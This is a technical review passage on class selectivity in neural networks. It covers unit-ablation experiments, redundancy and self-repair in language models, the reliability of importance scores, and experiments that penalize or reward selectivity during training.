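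A class usually depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues chose one class at a time and repeatedly deleted whichever conv5 unit reduced its accuracy most. Averaged over all classes, deleting 5 units lowered the chosen class's accuracy by about 28 points and deleting 10 lowered it by more than 40, while deleting units at random had a negligible effect. Because this procedure selects units by the damage they do, it shows how few units a class can depend on but does not test how well selectivity would have identified them.

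Zhou and colleagues tested whether deleting a unit harms single classes more than deleting a random direction in the same layer. To delete a random direction, they randomly rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the result back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than deleting a unit, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last block of a ResNet18. Class information is therefore concentrated in units to some extent.

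Training can change how much the damage from deleting a single unit is concentrated in one class. Batch normalization reduced the damage to the worst-affected class. Dropout of whole feature maps in conv5 reduced it much more for deletions in that layer, but lowered accuracy by 2 points and increased the damage from deletions in the preceding layer.

### Redundant units

Suppose a network classifies an animal as a cat whenever the outputs of two units, A and B, add up to more than 2. Both units output 3 for every cat and 0 for every other animal. Deleting either unit leaves a sum of 3 for every cat, so no classification changes. Deleting both makes the sum always 0, so the network no longer recognises any cats.

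Amjad and colleagues use a pair of identical neurons like this to show the limits of scoring neurons separately. They also describe the opposite case, in which neither neuron alone carries information about the class, but the two together determine it. For example, each neuron could be on for half of the cats and half of the other animals, with exactly one on if the animal is a cat and both or neither on otherwise. The table shows the accuracy lost in the two cases if half of the animals are cats and the intact network makes no mistakes.

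| Network | Selectivity index of each unit | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Exactly one unit on for a cat | 0 | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points |

Single deletions make the perfectly selective units look useless and the completely unselective ones look essential. Deleting both copies in the first network does more damage than the two single deletions combined, while deleting both units in the second does only half as much as that network's two single deletions combined.

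Trained language models contain groups that resemble the two copies. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. They first deleted all the other MLP neurons in the six layers that contain these neurons, except four that are nearly always active, which gave a divergence of 0.06. Also deleting any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but deleting two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, adding a third raised it to 2.20, and deleting all six raised it to 4.56.

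The six neurons contributed unequally. One neuron in layer 14 restored most of the behaviour without the other five, yet deleting it from the full group changed almost nothing. Other groups cannot compensate for a lost neuron. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, deleting a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme example in Llama-3.2-1B. They identified four units, deleted every combination of them and measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The intact model had a perplexity of 17.9. Deleting one, two or three of the units raised it to between 18.1 and 24.9, but deleting all four raised it to about 1.6 million. An experimenter who deleted no more than three units at a time would have missed this effect.

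### Deleting pairs and whole rankings

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* tests pairs of units in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network has 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and recognises 94.6% of handwritten digits. Deleting unit 12 in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined the recognition of four digits. Deleting unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, and deleting unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4. Unit 19, which mattered mainly for one digit, was therefore easier to interpret than unit 12 but much less important for overall accuracy.

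Deleting some pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. With units 12 and 19 both deleted, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had recognised after either single deletion. The paper takes this as evidence of redundancy, but the two units need not carry the same information. If the correct digit's score is 5 higher than the next highest score and each unit contributes 3 to that difference, the network still classifies the image correctly after either deletion but not after both, even if one unit detects loops and the other detects strokes.

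The paper also describes deleting a quarter of the filters in one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19. One more pass through the training data brought accuracy back to within 1 point of its original value, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Even after repeated rounds of deletion had removed about 80% of a layer's filters, retraining restored accuracy to within 4 points. The trained network clearly depended on those filters, but it could be retrained to do the task almost as well without them.

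Amjad and colleagues also removed groups larger than pairs, using cumulative ablation. They deleted neurons in order of selectivity or another measure, without restoring any, and tracked the error as more neurons were removed. They preferred this to single deletions because their networks had many more neurons than necessary, so removing one often had no visible effect.

These experiments tested whether selective neurons matter more, and they also showed how much redundancy a layer contained. The CIFAR-10 network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the top-ranked neurons in its fourth hidden layer were deleted, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. A typical neuron in that group would look unimportant if deleted alone, and a ranking of individual neurons cannot show which 100 to keep.

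Selectivity can also be a poor guide to which neurons to keep. In the second hidden layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing, deleting the least selective neurons did more damage than deleting neurons at random. Amjad and colleagues point out that ranking by selectivity could favour neurons that all respond to the same easily recognised class. A network that kept only those neurons could identify that class but might not be able to tell the others apart.

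### Units that are both selective and highly active

For each class, Hayne and colleagues measured how much more strongly each unit responded to that class than to others, and how strongly it responded overall. They used these two measures to divide every layer into sixteen equal groups, ranging from low to high on both, and deleted one group at a time. They measured damage as the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

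The tests covered 50 classes in AlexNet and eight each in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. On average, deleting the most selective and active group of units did the most damage in all four networks. Few other groups had much effect in AlexNet and VGG16, but some less selective groups also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The damage varied greatly between classes. Deleting the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, whereas no deletion of a group in any layer pushed "junco", a small bird, down by more than 60.

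Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise each class from the activations of one group of units. Probes did well on groups that responded strongly to the class and also on groups that responded much more strongly to the other classes. Deleting groups of the second kind did not affect the network's ability to identify the class, so these units carried information about the class that the network did not need for its answer.

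The method favours active units in two ways. Hayne and colleagues measured selectivity as the difference between two average activations, without dividing by their sum, so a unit with averages of 90 and 70 counts as more selective than one with averages of 2 and 0. They also set deleted units to zero, which changes a unit more if it is usually very active. Replacing each deleted unit's activation with its mean instead would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about the class.

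### Self-repair

In the two-copy network, B produces the same output whether or not A is present. In language models, however, later components often change their output after a deletion and partly compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer in two ways in a language model with 7 billion parameters completing factual statements. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers should also work less well without their usual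 input.

Two changes explained the difference. After McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer (which moves information between tokens), a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to compensate in this way.

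McGrath and colleagues point out that a small total effect in the 2018 deletion experiments on image networks does not show that a component is unimportant. They suggest that networks may be most likely to repair the loss of their more important components. However, they did not test image networks, and they disabled whole layers, which are far larger than single units.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in several families of models and on ordinary text. In its worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, so later components have repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied so much between tokens that the average was little use for predicting the repair on a particular token. Sometimes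 the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer produces its scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If deleting a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to a small number of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less once the head is deleted.

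*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores for single units can fail badly when other units act as backups. In its test, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the preference for the correct name. That name originally led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changed the lead by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

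They prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if one looks only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of deleting it from the intact model. They therefore delete each candidate twice, first with the main heads present and then with them removed, and rank candidates by how much more damage the second deletion does. This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

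Researchers disagree about whether these backups are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating units already oppose the main signal in the intact model. Suppose that a neuron adds 1.0 to an answer's score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.4. Deleting the neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6. This drop equals the neuron's net contribution in the intact model, and no unit has switched on to repair the damage.

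Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values towards the values they would have for the opposite answer, and measured how much 81 later units and directions contributed at each step. If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay level until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main signal.

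This is good evidence against a switch, but only for one task and one token position. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 candidates because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may be different elsewhere. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. The growing damage that Gong and colleagues measured does not establish whether units switch, because a unit that stops opposing the signal could also become more important after the main heads are gone.

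### Whether importance scores repeat

Importance scores are useful only if a second measurement gives similar results. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, checked this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP neurons. A neuron's importance was how much removing it raised the model's loss on its own written reasoning about school mathematics problems. Mishra split the problems in half, scored neurons on each half, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

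| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single neurons from one half barely predicted their ranking from the other. The median effect of removing a neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone could produce. Scores became reasonably stable only for groups of about 100 neurons.

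Scores this unreliable would make a real relationship with selectivity look weak. If two halves correlate at 0.059, the standard correction puts the reliability of scores from the full set at about 0.11. Even a perfect predictor of true importance would then correlate with the measured scores at only about 0.33, the square root of 0.11. A weak correlation between selectivity and importance is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how reliable the importance scores are.

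Mishra then compared the effect of removing each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of its members' individual scores. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the summed scores predicted a fall in all 50. The group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra attributes this to individual effects cancelling, but cancelling effects would give small sums, and these were large and all had the same sign. A small systematic error in each score could produce that pattern. Mishra estimated the scores from gradients, and their rank correlation with the effects of actual deletions was only 0.65, so the comparison is weak evidence about how neurons' effects combine.

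The threshold of 100 neurons comes from one model family and one kind of problem, and it does not rule out that a single neuron can matter. Mishra averaged the loss over long passages of reasoning, so a neuron that was essential for a few tokens would have had little effect on the result. On a narrower task, Ahmad and colleagues found a single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that carried 53% of the effect on true-or-false answers.

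## Penalizing and rewarding class selectivity during training

Deleting units from a trained network cannot show whether it could have learned its task without selective units, because training has already adapted the rest of the network to them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the loss to change selectivity during training. They reasoned that if selectivity harms the network, as the negative correlations in the 2018 deletion experiments suggested, reducing it should raise accuracy. If the network needs selectivity, accuracy should fall, and if selectivity is only a by-product of training, accuracy should stay the same.

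### The selectivity regularizer

An image classifier normally learns by minimizing its cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted a second term, which they call the class selectivity regularizer:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

mean selectivity = (1/L) Σ over layers of [(1/U) Σ over units of the class selectivity index]

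L is the number of hidden convolutional layers, and U is the number of units (feature maps) in a layer. The experimenter chooses α. Because training minimizes the loss, a positive α rewards selectivity, a negative α penalizes it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

The size of α determines how heavily the loss weights selectivity relative to accuracy. At α = −1, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the predicted probability of the correct class from 50% to 57% on every image.

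Every layer has the same weight in this average. In ResNet18, the narrowest layers have 64 feature maps and the widest have 512, so a given change in one unit's index affects the loss eight times as much in the narrowest layers as in the widest. The regularizer controls only the average, so a mean of 0.12 could in principle come from layers in which about one unit in eight is perfectly selective and the rest are not selective at all.

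During training, the regularizer uses the index computed on each minibatch, the group of images the network processes between weight updates. ResNet18's minibatches contained 4,096 images, or about 20 for each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. With so few images per class, the noisy unit from the section on the index, whose activations are unrelated to class, would score roughly 0.23 by chance. The penalty therefore also discourages variation unrelated to class. Leavitt and Morcos used the whole test set to compute the selectivity values they report.

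### Lowering selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α, each starting from different random weights. The table shows how far they could lower selectivity and how accuracy on test images changed.

| Network | Training set | Mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
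| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet18 did best at α = −1, where its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Every tested value of α between −0.1 and −2.5 improved accuracy significantly. Accuracy returned to its original level at α = −3 and fell increasingly beyond α = −3.5, where mean selectivity was 0.10. The published version of the paper adds ResNet50, which gained about 1 percentage point on Tiny ImageNet, although with only five copies per setting.

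On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but the networks could lose most of their selectivity without a large drop in accuracy. With a selectivity index of 0.01, a unit responds only about 2% more strongly to its favourite class than to the average of the others. At that level, ResNet20 still classified almost nine in ten images correctly, compared with one in ten for random guessing. Accuracy dropped substantially only when α was −30 or lower.

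Those large losses do not show that the network needed its last traces of selectivity, because at α = −30 the regularizer is so strong that ignoring the image can give a lower training loss than classifying it correctly. A perfect classifier with a mean selectivity of 0.22 would have a training loss of 6.6. A network that ignored the image and gave all ten classes equal probability would have no selectivity and a training loss of 2.3, all from cross-entropy.

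These experiments are good evidence that the networks learned more selectivity than they needed. The evidence that selectivity harmed them is weaker, because the gain appeared only on Tiny ImageNet. That dataset has only 500 training images per class, so ResNet18 may have benefited from an additional constraint on what it could learn. Leavitt and Morcos kept the learning-rate schedule and the penalty on large weights the same at every α. Comparing the selectivity penalty with other constraints, each tuned separately, would show whether selectivity was the problem.

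Leavitt and Morcos also applied the regularizer to only a few layers at a time. Penalizing selectivity in the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. Penalizing it in the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy only when the penalty was weak, and then by less than half a percentage point. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy. Selectivity seems to be less useful in early layers than in late ones, which agrees with the deletion experiments.

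### Other measures of the same units

A network can lower the index without making its units less informative. Adding 10 to every activation of the cat unit from the first section would cut its index from 0.71 to 0.11. Its activations would still differ between images by the same amounts, and the next layer could subtract the 10. A network penalized for selectivity might therefore just raise its units' baseline activity.

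Precision does not have this weakness, because adding a constant leaves the order of the images unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos computed it over each unit's top 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and top 50 for Tiny ImageNet, which match the number of test images per class. Precision fell consistently when they penalized selectivity, so a raised baseline cannot be the whole explanation. Mutual information showed nearly the same pattern, though they hesitate to draw strong conclusions from it.

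When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity, precision rose in ResNet18, but in ResNet20 it rose reliably only for small α. They suspect that some of ResNet20's units reached a high index by outputting zero for most images. For example, the unit in the section on the index that responds to only ten cat images has an index of 1 but would have a precision of only 0.11. Its top 1,000 images would include 990 with an activation of zero, and about a tenth of those would be cats by chance.

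Leavitt and Morcos then replaced the index in the loss with d-prime, computed between the class that activates a unit most and the other classes. D-prime is also unaffected by a raised baseline, and its rank correlation with the index across units was 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. Rewarding d-prime quickly reduced accuracy, while penalizing it had smaller effects. Unlike lowering the index, lowering d-prime did not improve ResNet18's accuracy.

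This is another reason to doubt that selectivity itself was hurting ResNet18's performance. It is not conclusive, because a network can also lower d-prime by making its units respond less consistently within a class, and the harm from that could cancel out a benefit from lower selectivity. The finding that networks can do without much of their selectivity holds for both measures.

### Raising selectivity

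Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet18 the decline was significant even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy declined faster and had dropped 5 points by α = 0.7. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy immediately even in the last three layers, where more selectivity might be expected to help the output.

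Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary training already produces about as much selectivity as a network can tolerate, because accuracy fell much faster when they rewarded selectivity than when they penalized it. With the penalty and the reward each at a strength of 2, networks trained with the penalty were 6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained with the reward.

Part of this contrast comes from the loss function. Mean selectivity started at 0.35, so a penalty could lower it by at most 0.35, while a reward could raise it by up to 0.65. At the same strength, the reward could therefore reduce the loss by almost twice as much as the penalty could. At α = 5, raising selectivity from 0.35 to 1 would reduce the loss by 3.25, enough to offset a roughly 26-fold drop in the probability of the correct class. A collapse in accuracy at that strength is therefore weak evidence that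 selective units are harmful.

The decline at α = 0.1 is better evidence. At that setting, extra selectivity could reduce a network's loss by at most 0.065, the same reduction as from raising the probability of the correct class from 50% to about 53%.

Leavitt and Morcos checked several other explanations for the decline, including the possibility that the regularizer had killed units. If a weight update makes a ReLU unit output zero for every training image, the unit no longer receives a gradient that could change its weights, so it keeps outputting zero. In ResNet20, the number of these dead units grew roughly in proportion to α. Dead units have a selectivity index of zero, so they also distorted the average, and the relationship between α and selectivity became more regular once Leavitt and Morcos excluded them.

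They then retrained ResNet20 with leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through when their input is negative. This eliminated dead units, but accuracy still collapsed at high α. In ResNet18, dead units appeared only at α = 30 and above and never exceeded 3% of the total. Dead units therefore cannot explain the harm.

Excessive sparsity does not seem to explain the initial loss of accuracy. In ResNet18, more than a tenth of units were silent for at least half the images only at α = 10 and above, and accuracy had already fallen by more than 4 points at lower values of α. In ResNet20, most units still responded to over 80% of images at α = 0.7.

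This check counts a feature map as responding if its average activation is above zero, which takes only one active position. By this standard, nearly all of ResNet18's units responded to nearly every image at most values of α. The check rules out units that were completely inactive for most images, but some units could have been nearly inactive for most images and strongly active for a few.

Finally, the reward didn't seem to lock units into the classes they preferred at the start. Leavitt and Morcos found that practically every unit changed its preferred class at least once during training. In ResNet18, units changed preferred classes less often only when α was 0.3 or higher, but accuracy had already dropped at 0.1 and 0.2. Increasing α gradually over the first five epochs (passes through the training images) slightly reduced the loss of accuracy, so some of that loss probably came from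 the regularizer forcing the network into bad solutions early in training.

### Selectivity in combinations of units

The main objection to the penalty experiments is that the network might move its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Suppose that unit A responds only to cats and unit B only to dogs. A network could replace them with their sum and with their difference plus a constant:

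| Unit | Activation for cats | Activation for dogs | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A + B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A − B + 10 | 13 | 7 | 0.3 |

The average index falls from 1 to 0.15, but no information is lost. The next layer can recover A exactly by adding the two new units' activations, subtracting 10 and halving the result. If this happened in the experiments, they would show only that selectivity need not be aligned with individual units, and a network might still depend on selective directions.

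Leavitt and Morcos tested this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two layers for the same images. It finds a weighted sum of units in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The version they used turns the correlations into a distance, which is zero if one layer is a rotation or any other reversible mixture of the other's units. The old and new units in the table would therefore have a distance of zero.

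Two trained networks always differ somewhat because they start from different random weights. As a baseline for this difference, Leavitt and Morcos used the distances within the 190 pairs formed by the 20 copies trained with the same penalty. They compared these with the 400 distances between penalized and ordinary networks. If the penalty only led the network to mix its units differently, the two sets of distances should be about the same.

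The distances between penalized and ordinary networks were significantly larger at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet18. They also grew as the penalty became stronger. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the same representation. This does not prove that selectivity disappeared, because the networks could have differed in other ways.

In their other test, Leavitt and Morcos looked for hidden selectivity directly by searching each layer for a rotation of the activations that maximized the average index. They required the new axes to stay at right angles, since otherwise the search would point all of them in the single most selective direction. They chose the rotation using one set of images and measured selectivity on another.

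The best rotation always had higher average selectivity than the units themselves, as expected from a search for selective directions. But its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. If the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to other directions, the search should have recovered it. The penalty therefore seems to have removed some selectivity, on average over layers.

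In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best rotation was very similar at every penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that their closeness to the output protects these layers from the regularizer. The output neurons are selective by design and compute weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so that layer has to contain combinations of units that separate the classes. In late layers, the penalty probably moved much of the selectivity from individual units to combinations of units.

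Leavitt and Morcos call the result of the search an upper bound, but the search may not have found the best rotation, so the true maximum could be higher. They also had to subtract the lowest activation on each new axis, as they did for leaky ReLUs, so one unusually low activation can reduce the index. Comparing the index across penalty strengths is safer than relying on any single value.

Early layers can be useful without selective units or directions. The published version suggests that correlations between units may help later layers separate the classes. In the previous section's example, which is an extreme case, two units together identified every cat although neither had any selectivity.

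### Corrupted and adversarial images

Selectivity could still have benefits that accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same regularizer to test whether selectivity affects how well networks perform on altered images.

Lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic damage, such as noise and blur. Part of this may be because the networks were better classifiers in general, since the same kind of penalty on selectivity also improved ResNet18's accuracy on undamaged Tiny ImageNet images.

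Networks trained to be more selective kept more of their accuracy under strong adversarial attacks, which alter an image very slightly to make the network misclassify it. Leavitt and Morcos used attacks that calculate how each pixel affects the loss. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

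So the best level of selectivity depends on the kind of disturbance, and a network's designer may have to trade one kind of robustness for the other. The adversarial result needs some caution, because an attack of this type can fail when the calculated gradients are a poor guide to the network's behaviour, and another attack might still succeed. Raising selectivity also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which would be a serious drawback in a defence.

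Leavitt and Morcos looked for an explanation in a layer's dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality in their early layers, and adversarial images increased early-layer dimensionality more than corrupted images did. These results fit the idea that low selectivity leaves more directions for an attacker to exploit. But the regularizer changed both selectivity and dimensionality, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them affected robustness.

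### Later experiments

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites both sets of experiments as evidence that selectivity is not a precondition for good performance. Few researchers seem to have repeated them. Ranadive and colleagues applied the regularizer at a larger scale, to a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, but excluded the network's last and most selective module. A penalty of α = −1 made little difference to accuracy, and even α = −20 did almost no harm if it began after the first few epochs. Rewarding selectivity early in training did not help.

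Their results support the claim that trained networks need little selectivity outside the last layers, but do not reproduce the gain from lowering it. The study is not an independent replication, because Leavitt and Morcos also co-wrote it. The network was again a convolutional image classifier, and Ranadive and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalize to networks trained on language.

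No published experiment appears to have applied this regularizer to a transformer or a language model. Doing so would not be straightforward, because ordinary text has no class labels. If each possible next token counted as a class, there would be tens of thousands of classes, most of them missing from a typical minibatch. Many transformers also use functions that produce negative activations, so the index would have to be modified.

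More recent research on such models has measured selectivity without changing it. *Feature contamination* computed its variant of the index in two versions of CLIP, one of them a transformer. Dravid and colleagues found that, in the OPT and Qwen-2.5 language models, the vocabulary kurtosis of neurons that recur across independently trained models is higher in larger models, while that of other neurons stays near zero. Larger models are also more capable, but a correlation with size cannot show whether selective neurons contribute to their capability. To find out, someone would have to train language models that differ only in how selective their neurons are and compare them.

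## When in training selectivity matters

The experiments so far do not explain why networks learn selective units that they can later do without. These units might be useful early in training and then remain after they are no longer needed. Deleting units from trained networks cannot test this, nor can penalizing selectivity with constant strength throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues therefore measured, deleted and penalized selective units at different points in training.

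### A rise and fall within a few epochs

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. After every epoch they computed the class selectivity index of each unit on the 50,000 validation images. They expected selectivity to rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does.

Average selectivity jumped in all four of the network's modules during the first epoch. In the first three, it then fell rapidly for three to five epochs and changed only slowly after that. It settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two modules and 0.4 in the third. In the last module, it stayed high and ended at about 0.7.

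In a run that they saved ten times per epoch, the selectivity index had already risen in every module after 2,000 minibatches of 128 images, about a fifth of the first epoch. They conclude that the selective units in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network are vestigial, left over from a phase of training in which they were useful.

Part of the peak could be due to chance, which raises the index most for units that are rarely active. A unit active on a random tenth of the validation images would typically have an index of about 0.44. If units were more sparsely active in the first epoch than later, their average index would be higher for that reason alone. Recomputing the index with shuffled labels at each epoch would show how much of the peak is due to chance.

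The peak also depends on the network. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in the last two modules. Ranadive and colleagues suggest this is because these networks have fewer layers and far fewer channels per layer.

### Deleting units at different epochs

To test whether selective units matter more at some points in training, they applied cumulative ablation to the network at various epochs. They set one module's units to zero, starting with the most selective, and used a random order as a control. They rescaled accuracy to run from 0 to 100 at every epoch and calculated the area under each curve. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster.

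In the first and third modules, deleting units from most to least selective did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. The effect was strongest in the third module and unclear in the second. Random deletion did about the same damage at every epoch.

But random deletion did more damage than selective deletion at every epoch in all three modules, so selective units mattered less than typical units even when they mattered most. In the last module, next to the output, however, deleting selective units first did more damage than random deletion throughout training.

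Because of the rescaling, a fall in accuracy from 20% to 10% in an early epoch counts as the same amount of damage as a fall from 70% to 35% in a late one. Selective units therefore support a larger share of the network's correct answers early in training than later, but that share may be a smaller number of answers.

### Penalizing selectivity at different times

The main evidence that early selectivity is useful comes from changing when the selectivity penalty applies. Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty to the first three modules, with a strength of α = −20, but not to the last one.

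| When the penalty was on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Much lower than without a penalty, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Almost the same as without a penalty |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

The harm also depended on the penalty's strength. Starting the penalty at epoch 0 made little difference to accuracy at α = −1, lowered it somewhat at −5, and lowered it significantly at −10 and −20.

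They conclude that selectivity during the first epoch is critical to successful training. "Critical" seems too strong, because the network in the last row of the table trained under the penalty for the whole early phase and still recovered. Lasting harm occurred only when a strong penalty was applied throughout training, and one epoch of ordinary training was enough to prevent it.

The size of the penalty may explain this, as with the strongest penalties on CIFAR-10, even if selectivity has no special role. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 6.9. At α = −20, an average index of 0.35 in the penalized modules adds 7.0, so keeping the index low can reduce an untrained network's total loss at least as much as learning to classify. After an epoch of ordinary training, the network can already classify many images and may be able to reduce its selectivity without losing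 that ability.

The penalty may also have suppressed variation unrelated to class, which can happen if it is computed on minibatches with few images per class. Ranadive and colleagues used minibatches of 256 images, which typically contain about 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with only one image for about 198 of them. Leavitt and Morcos computed the penalty on each minibatch, and Ranadive and colleagues may have done the same. Early in training, a network might need units that respond much more strongly to some images than to others, whether or not those responses follow class boundaries.

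Penalizing selectivity from the start of training also harmed the smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, although their first two modules had no early peak in selectivity to suppress. Their third module did have one, so the result does not contradict the proposed role of the peak. Penalizing only the first two modules would be a better test, because suppressing a peak could not explain any resulting harm.

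Adding selectivity early did not help either. Rewarding selectivity in the first three modules for four epochs, with α = 10 or 20, pushed the index close to 1 and made the networks perform much worse. Weaker rewards of α = 1 and 5 on all four modules also reduced performance, even when they lasted only one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues infer that ordinary training produces roughly the right amount of selectivity.

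Penalizing selectivity and rewarding it both made networks predict a few classes too often during the first few epochs. This is surprising for the penalty, which might be expected to make predictions more even. The paper suggests that a network without selective units has trouble learning at first and overfits to a few classes. The overprediction could also be a general symptom of disturbed training, since changing selectivity in either direction produced it.

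### The shortcut explanation

Ranadive and colleagues propose that early layers become selective because the network is almost linear when training begins. In a fully linear network, each layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so many layers can do no more than one. The early layers can then learn crude class signals directly, such as a response to blue that slightly favours sharks. Skip connections carry these signals to later layers, which use them as a shortcut to a rough first classification.

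Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers. For each layer, it calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first module's agreement with both the last module and the output layer was high for the first few epochs, then fell and stayed low. The other pairs of modules showed a similar trend.

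High CKA does not establish that the layers share class signals. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that similarities between the input images can produce high CKA. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of any network, so even random networks that behave differently can appear alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, adds that CKA can overestimate similarity when features occur together. For example, one layer could respond to blue water and another to the shape of a shark, and both would still group many of the same images.

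CKA is also insensitive to much of what a layer contains. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the principal components (the independent directions of variation) of a layer's activations, starting with the smallest. Almost all of them had to be deleted before the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random weights. Two layers could therefore have a high CKA because both respond strongly to brightness, even if only one separates the classes.

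Similarity between layers also does not show that the network is linear, or that later layers use the signals from earlier ones. One could test the second claim by blocking the early modules' most selective units from the skip connections during the first epoch and checking whether selectivity in the last module still rises.

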